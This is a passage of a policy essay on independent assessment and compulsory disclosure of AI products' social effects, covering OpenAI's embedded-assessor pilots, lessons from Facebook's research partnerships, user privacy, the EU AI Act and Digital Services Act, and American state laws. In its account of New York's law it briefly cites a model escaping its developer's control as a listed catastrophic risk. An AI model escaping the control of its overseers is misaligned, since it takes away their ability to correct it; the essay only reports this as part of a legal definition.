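OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of assessment. But the critics seem to be right about the gap. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access is not "employee-like", and it had no reason to play down an agreement it had just negotiated.

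In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but agrees that they don't meet Altman's commitment. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

### Redactions, delays and conversations with staff

The most important rules in these agreements concern what happens after an assessor finds something.

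OpenAI can ask Apollo and Transluce to remove confidential information from their reports, including evidence for their conclusions. It can't demand redactions from Apollo simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both organisations are allowed to tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". This right is a considerable improvement on the 2025 contracts, because a reader who learns that OpenAI removed the main evidence for a claim can at least give the claim less weight or ask why.

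Transluce will also publish which access requests OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, and OpenAI's board-level safety committee will receive the full report. But OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on every request for more access.

The rule about conversations is harder to defend. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects the company from gossip. But suppose an engineer told an embedded social scientist that managers had cancelled a study of loneliness. A cancelled study may leave no documents, so she might depend on the company to confirm an embarrassing story about itself. Under Apollo's terms, she could still report that the company had declined to confirm something and explain how that limited her conclusions.

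Delaying publication makes sense for a security flaw, which a criminal could exploit before engineers fix it, but it makes less sense for most social effects. If a study found that a chatbot makes teenagers dependent, parents could act on the finding at once, and nobody could use it to attack anyone. A company could reasonably ask for two or three weeks to correct factual errors, but a longer delay would mostly help it manage publicity.

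No AI company has announced an embedded assessor for social effects. Brundage and colleagues would have assessors cover these effects, since one of their four categories of risk includes addiction to AI and chatbots that make self-harm easier. Six weeks or four months is too short to follow teenagers' lives, but it is long enough to check a company's own figures. An assessor at OpenAI could read a random sample of conversations that the company's software had and hadn't flagged for suicidal planning, and publish the error rates. Outsiders would then know how far to trust the estimate that 0.15% of weekly users have such conversations, without seeing any of the conversations.

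### What went wrong at Facebook

Facebook's history suggests that good contracts are not enough if the company alone prepares the data.

Two American academics announced Social Science One with Facebook in 2018. Charities paid for the research, academics chose the projects, and Facebook had no right to approve papers, which addressed many of the usual concerns about independence. But the researchers waited a long time for data, partly because Facebook struggled to release it without exposing its users. Facebook added random noise to many of the figures to protect privacy.

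Nobody outside Facebook noticed that the data left out many users until 2021, when an Italian researcher compared them with a separate report Facebook had published. Researchers who study chatbots may not be able to make that kind of comparison, because other people's chats are never public. Someone independent would need to draw a sample from the chatbot company's raw records and check that the researchers' copy matched it.

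Meta's studies of the 2020 American election had a different weakness. The outside academics had the final say over the content of their papers, but Meta's employees handled the raw data. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who observed the project, called this "independence by permission". He thought the studies were rigorous, but he didn't think other companies and universities should copy the arrangement. The academics could study only the questions they knew to ask, and Meta's staff knew far more than they did about what the data contained.

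An AI company could also give researchers a dated list of every change to the product, which would avoid much of the confusion that Meta's temporary election measures caused. ChatGPT can change several times during a year-long study, and a researcher who sees teenagers' use fall in March needs to know whether OpenAI altered the memory feature in February.

These projects produced research that nobody could have done without the companies' cooperation. Their failures came from late delivery, unchecked data, unannounced changes and company staff doing the analysis. An agreement with an AI company could address each of these problems, for example by setting a delivery date and letting outside researchers run their own code on the records.

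### User privacy

Companies have good reasons not to share everything with researchers, and the best is their users' privacy. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and crimes, and most don't expect researchers to read those conversations. Removing names doesn't solve this. A teenager's conversations may mention his school, his football team and his sister's operation, which would be enough for a classmate to recognise him.

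Aggregated data are the safest option. The company releases totals, hides small groups and perhaps adds noise, as Facebook did. But this also hides rare problems. To take an invented example, suppose a company's noise typically moves each total up or down by about 100 users. That makes no practical difference to a total of 1.2 million. But if 150 thirteen-year-olds in one region showed signs of planning suicide, the published figure might easily be 50 or 250. Researchers also can't use totals to follow one person over time, so they would miss the slow changes that worry psychologists most.

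Researchers can do more detailed work in a secure room. The US Census Bureau lets approved researchers analyse confidential records in guarded research centres. The researchers swear to protect the information, and officials check their results before anything leaves. An AI company could let researchers study conversations in the same way, or it could run their code on records they never see. This takes money and staff time, and researchers may have to travel and wait. Other scientists can't easily repeat the work, because they would have to go through the same process.

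Securing the data doesn't mean users have consented to a stranger reading their private chats. Researchers could intrude less by having software sort the conversations and reading only a small sample to check its accuracy, but they would then miss whatever the software was bad at recognising.

A company could instead ask a random sample of users to share their records and fill in questionnaires for a year, with parents' agreement for younger teenagers. People who agree may differ from those who refuse, but the company could publish how the two groups compare on measures such as age and hours of use. Researchers who collect donated chats on their own can't make that comparison because they have no data on the people who didn't reply.

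### Trade secrets, copying and misuse

Companies also worry about trade secrets. This is a serious objection to releasing weights or training methods, but a much weaker one to sharing most information about social effects. A competitor that knew how many teenagers use a model after midnight might learn something about the market, but little about how to build the model. For the few questions that can't be answered without trade secrets, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the secrets to a small part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They note that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors and potential buyers, but under this arrangement everyone else has to trust the auditors' word.

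A rival might also copy a model by collecting its answers and training another model on them. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that people can do this with ordinary paid access, and can also use it to extract training data or get round safeguards. Since every paying customer already poses these risks, a few hundred identified academics add little to them. A company could cap the number of queries each academic may send, but too low a cap would prevent the fairness audits for which large numbers of queries are most useful.

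The risk of misuse is greater when testers receive a model without its safeguards, as some of OpenAI's testers for biological and cyber risks have. Most researchers on social effects do not need such a model. They want to know how the product affects its users, so they should study the version those users get.

Someone could still pose as a researcher to avoid suspension, so companies usually vet applicants. Vetting takes time and tends to exclude journalists and people without a university post, including artists such as Southen. A company that decides who qualifies can also show favouritism. An outside body could do the vetting under published rules and let rejected applicants appeal.

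| Protection | What it guards against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregated data | Identifying users | Rare harms vanish, and nobody can follow one person over time |
| Secure room | Leaks of conversations or trade secrets | Money, delay, and results that others struggle to repeat |
| Consent from users | Reading private chats without permission | Those who agree may not be typical |
| Vetted researchers | Misuse and copying | Delay, and the exclusion of people without institutions |

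Companies can match the protection to the sensitivity of the request. They could publish the total number of teenagers who chat after midnight. But a study that links a year of conversations to hospital records should happen in a secure room, with consent, and someone other than the company should decide who gets in.

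## Should the law require publication and access?

As of December 2026, the law requires the largest AI developers to publish a lot about catastrophic risks but very little about their products' effects on jobs, mental health or children. The main exception is the European Union's Digital Services Act, which will apply to at least part of ChatGPT from January 2027.

A law can require a company to carry out an impact assessment, to report it to an authority or to publish it. Parents and researchers benefit directly only from publication.

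| Law | What the company must do | What an authority receives | What the public sees | Work, mental health or children? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses (from December 2027) | Some deployers assess effects on fundamental rights | The results | A summary, from most public bodies | In part |
| EU AI Act, most advanced models | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Risk and incident reports | A summary, where necessary | Barely |
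| EU Digital Services Act (ChatGPT from January 2027) | Assess and reduce risks, pay for a yearly audit | The full assessment and audit | Both, without confidential parts | Mental health and children |
| California's SB 53 | Plan for catastrophic risks | Incident reports | The plan, and a report on each new model | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Register and plan for catastrophic risks | Incident reports | The plan, and a report on each new model | No |
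| California's SB 243 | Have a procedure for suicidal users of companion chatbots | A yearly count of referrals to crisis services | The procedure and the count | Mental health and children |

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires impact assessments from deployers rather than developers. *Article 27* applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge people's credit or to price life and health insurance. Before they first use a high-risk system, they must describe how they will use it, whom it may harm and how, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then send the results to a regulator.

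Whether anyone else sees the results depends on the type of deployer. Public authorities have to register their use in an EU database, and the entry includes a summary of the assessment's findings, according to the Commission's text of *Annex VIII*. Banks and insurers don't have to register. Police, migration and border agencies register in a non-public section, and under *Article 49* their entries leave out the summary.

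A state school that used AI to mark exams would therefore have to do an assessment, and parents could read a summary. A private company that used AI to reject job applicants usually wouldn't, although the Act treats hiring software as high-risk. A chatbot that a teenager confides in at home isn't on the high-risk list.

None of these assessments is compulsory yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed most of them until 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. EUbusiness reported the Council's final approval in June in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). One reason for the delay was that the bodies writing the technical standards had missed two deadlines, according to *AI Act* (2025), the European Parliament's continually updated timeline of the law.

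Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed companies and public bodies for *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and found that many didn't know how to assess risks to people's rights systematically. Both may be right, and the extra time will help only if someone uses it to write practical guidance.

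The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the Commission, lists 21 organisations that signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta isn't on the list.

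That chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four risks that every signatory must examine: biological and similar weapons, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. It lists public mental health, discrimination, economic security and the environment only as examples to consider when looking for further risks. A risk must also be specific to the most advanced capabilities. A developer could argue that loneliness doesn't qualify, because people can become dependent on a much weaker chatbot.

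Signatories must report some harm to individuals. If they think it reasonably likely that their model led to a death, they must tell the EU's AI Office within 10 days. The deadline is 15 days for serious harm to someone's physical or mental health. These rules could cover a death like Adam Raine's. But signatories send these incident reports, and the full risk report on each model, to officials. They publish a summary of the risk report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks.

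### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines, with extra duties for those that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. By January 2027, OpenAI must start assessing and reducing the service's risks to minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights and elections, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

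It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. The designation is based on the search feature, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations never involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that OpenAI also has to assess "related systems", and argue that the chat function may be one. If the Commission reads that phrase narrowly, OpenAI would have to examine what ChatGPT tells a 14-year-old who searches for diets, but not what it tells her over months of talking about her weight. Those months of conversation are much closer to what worries psychologists.

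The public will also have to wait for an assessment, because the company publishes it together with an outside audit, which comes later. The first platforms the Commission designated, in April 2023, published theirs in November 2024. If OpenAI takes as long, its first assessment will appear around the end of March 2028.

The Act also gives researchers a legal right to data. They apply to a national regulator rather than to the company. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, say who funds them and show that they can protect the data. Their project must help people understand the listed risks or judge what the company is doing about them. The company can ask the regulator to change the request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing them would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. It can't refuse a request because it objects to the research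 question.

This puts researchers in a much stronger position than relying on OpenAI to grant access voluntarily. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, is already using this right to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Researchers without this approval can collect whatever is publicly accessible on a service, but that helps less with a chatbot because the conversations are private. An economist studying job losses would struggle to qualify, since the Act's list of risks doesn't include unemployment.

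### American laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Both laws apply to "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. They must also tell the state about serious incidents, normally within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

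According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), New York defines a catastrophic risk as one where a model would contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model would also have to do this in one of a few listed ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. If a chatbot encouraged a hundred teenagers, one at a time, to harm themselves, this probably wouldn't count. Even when an incident does count, the report is exempt from New York's public records law, and California has a similar exemption.

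In New York the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Anthropic took in about $62,500 a minute in the first half of 2026, enough to pay a $1 million fine in 16 minutes. Bad publicity or a lawsuit would probably worry the company more.

Illinois has a similar law that takes effect in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

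California's SB 243 deals much more directly with social effects. It covers companion chatbots, which can meet a person's social needs over many conversations. Operators must publish their procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and the state will post the numbers online. No other American law comes as close to requiring companies to disclose a figure on mental health. But the figure could mislead, because if a company's referrals fell by half, its users might be in less distress or its software might be missing more of those who are.

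Colorado passed the most ambitious state law in 2024. It would have required deployers to write impact assessments for AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, although they could have kept the assessments private unless the attorney general asked for them. Legislators delayed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that starts in January 2027. The new law gives people notice when software influences such decisions and an explanation if the decision goes against them. It drops the impact assessments, so nobody has to find out how often the software counts against similar applicants.

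In Congress, two House members proposed the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It would require large developers to publish information about their models, pay for independent audits and report incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It too concentrates on catastrophic risk. The bill came out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The draft would have barred states for three years from passing or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

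The proposal that would reveal the most about AI's effects on work puts the duty to report on employers, who have information that developers lack. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would make large companies tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or decided not to replace because of AI. But a manager who has cut 50 jobs can rarely say exactly how many of them were due to AI, and will probably choose whichever answer looks better.

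### What the companies asked for

Most leading developers accept laws that resemble what they already publish, and would rather have one national law than fifty state laws. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asking the state to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code or a testing agreement with the federal government. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the following month, saying that it would prefer a federal law but that without common rules companies might cut back their disclosures to compete. Both companies welcomed New York's law in December 2025 and again asked Congress to act.

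Companies disagreed more about the EU's code. Google signed it in July 2025 but warned that it could slow down AI in Europe and expose trade secrets. xAI signed only part of it and said the rest would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act.

Some AI developers have also spent money on elections. Meta announced a fund in 2025 to support state candidates who favour the AI industry. In February 2026 Anthropic said it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has backed a rival group, Leading the Future, which campaigned against Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

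These statements mainly concern catastrophic risk, because that is what most of the laws cover. A company that supports SB 53 hasn't agreed to publish anything about loneliness or jobs. OpenAI came closest to that in January 2026, when it joined Common Sense Media in proposing a California ballot measure on children and chatbots that included independent safety audits. The two had been promoting competing measures, so OpenAI may have compromised to avoid a stricter one.

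### The case for compulsion

Voluntary reporting can put candid developers at a disadvantage. When OpenAI published an estimate of how many users showed signs of planning suicide, a worried parent might have switched to a chatbot whose developer had published nothing, without any reason to think it was safer. If every developer had to publish the same figure, each would be less likely to lose users for being honest, and the parent could compare the chatbots.

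A law can also define what companies must count. Google and Mistral counted their water use differently, and neither can make other companies adopt its definition.

Companies could solve part of this without a law. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, suggest that developers pay a deposit when they join a reporting scheme and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. Members would then have a reason to keep reporting when the news was bad. But the company with the most to hide, which is the one outsiders most need to hear from, can decline to join. So I think a voluntary scheme is a poor substitute for a law, though it could be a useful trial of one.

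The best objection is that legislators may require the wrong thing. Canada's questionnaire and New York City's hiring audits show that organisations can satisfy a rule while learning little about the people affected. A law is also slow to correct, whereas a voluntary report can change as soon as researchers find a better measure. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the first compulsory rights assessments will come more than six years later.

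Legislators can reduce this problem by writing the duty into the law and letting a regulator update the measures. For example, the law might require every large chatbot operator to publish yearly figures on how its product affects teenagers, and the regulator could decide which figures with advice from psychologists. Companies would still lobby the regulator, but they couldn't choose a flattering measure on their own.

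### Costs and small firms

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a Commission estimate that complying with the AI Act costs €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. That cost covers much more than an impact assessment. The upper figure is about 8% of annual revenue for a firm with revenue of €500,000, but less than 0.01% for one with €500 million. A uniform rule could therefore protect large companies from small competitors.

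SB 53 and the RAISE Act largely avoid this by setting a high threshold for size. That makes sense for catastrophic risks, which legislators assumed come from the most powerful models, but it works badly for social effects. Character.AI, whose companion chatbots were popular with teenagers, faced lawsuits from several families over suicide and self-harm, yet it was far below the $500 million threshold. A threshold based on the number of teenage users would fit the risk better. A small firm with many such users could fill in a short standard form, and the regulator could pay for the analysis.

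### Political pressure

Compulsory disclosure gives governments some control over what companies study and publish. A government might demand research on whether chatbots are politically biased but not on whether they put people out of work. A government can also weaken existing rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considered too burdensome.

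Regulators can face pressure from abroad as well. That same month, the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. American officials called the fine an attack on an American company. Weeks later the State Department barred five people from entering the United States. One was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Act, and the other four were campaigners against online hate and disinformation. OpenAI is also American, so the Commission may expect a similar reaction if it fines the company for refusing to give a psychologist data.

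Political pressure on regulators is a reason to let several bodies enforce the rules. If a law gives researchers the right to go to court over a refused request, they don't have to depend on a regulator to resist that pressure. The risk of pressure doesn't make voluntary disclosure a better option, because companies face it too and can respond to it in private.

### Compelled speech

In the United States, companies can also argue that a disclosure law violates the First Amendment by forcing them to speak. Courts are more lenient when a law requires companies to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a product or service, a test the Supreme Court set out in *Zauderer* in 1985.

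The most relevant case is *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), which concerned a 2022 California law. The law required online businesses to write assessments of how their services might harm children, and to show them to the attorney general on request. A federal appeals court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment, because businesses would have to give opinions on which content was harmful to children and then act on them. It made little difference to the ruling that the public wouldn't have seen the assessments.

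An American law that required a chatbot company to judge whether its product harms children might meet the same fate. A law that required the company to publish how many teenagers use the chatbot after midnight would be easier to defend, because that is a fact about the product. But the facts a legislature can most safely require companies to publish reveal the least about the product's effects, since they mostly show how common something is.

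A law could avoid this problem by requiring companies to run a specified test and publish the results. For example, a company could have to run a randomised trial of its chatbot's memory feature, using a standard loneliness questionnaire, and publish each group's average score. It wouldn't have to say whether any difference was harmful. The company might still object to having to run the experiment, and no court has ruled on such a law.

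The subject that companies must report on also affects whether a law survives in court. In another 2024 case, *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the same court blocked a requirement for social networks to report how they define and handle hate speech, extremism and misinformation. Suicidal planning is a less political subject than misinformation, so a requirement to publish figures on it should be easier to defend. xAI has challenged a different Californian law, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, but in March 2026 a judge declined to suspend it while the case continued.

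### Telling the government or telling the public

Kolt and colleagues propose that companies report to governments in confidence. Several of these researchers worked at Google DeepMind, which would have to make such reports.

The proposal would share information with governments, outside experts and other developers, but not with the public. Only governments would learn how developers build their models and how people use them. All three groups would learn about risks, harmful incidents, near misses and safeguards. A developer would receive other companies' reports only if it contributed its own, which would give it a reason to take part. To protect its reputation, it could remove its name from reports sent to rivals and experts.

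This is sensible for dangerous capabilities, because a detailed report on how a model helped someone design a virus could help the next person do the same. Kolt and colleagues also suggest penalties for false reports, and protection from legal liability that arises from reporting, so that companies don't avoid rigorous tests.

The case for secrecy is much weaker for social effects, because parents, teachers and doctors can act on the information themselves, whereas only specialists can do much about a new method of cyberattack. Under this scheme, statistics on how people use a model would go only to governments, although they are among the figures social scientists most need.

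Confidential reports also depend on officials who have the time and skill to read them. Narayan suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) that states could exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. More experts would then read each report, but the public still couldn't tell whether anyone had acted on it.

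The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Algorithms for Public Good* describes legislators as choosing between short public answers and detailed answers that only officials can read. A law could require both by making the company publish its figures and methods and give the regulator the evidence behind them. The regulator would then say publicly whether that evidence supported what the company had published.

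American regulators can already demand some of that evidence. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they measure and limit the harm that companion chatbots do to children. But the commission decides how much of their answers to publish.
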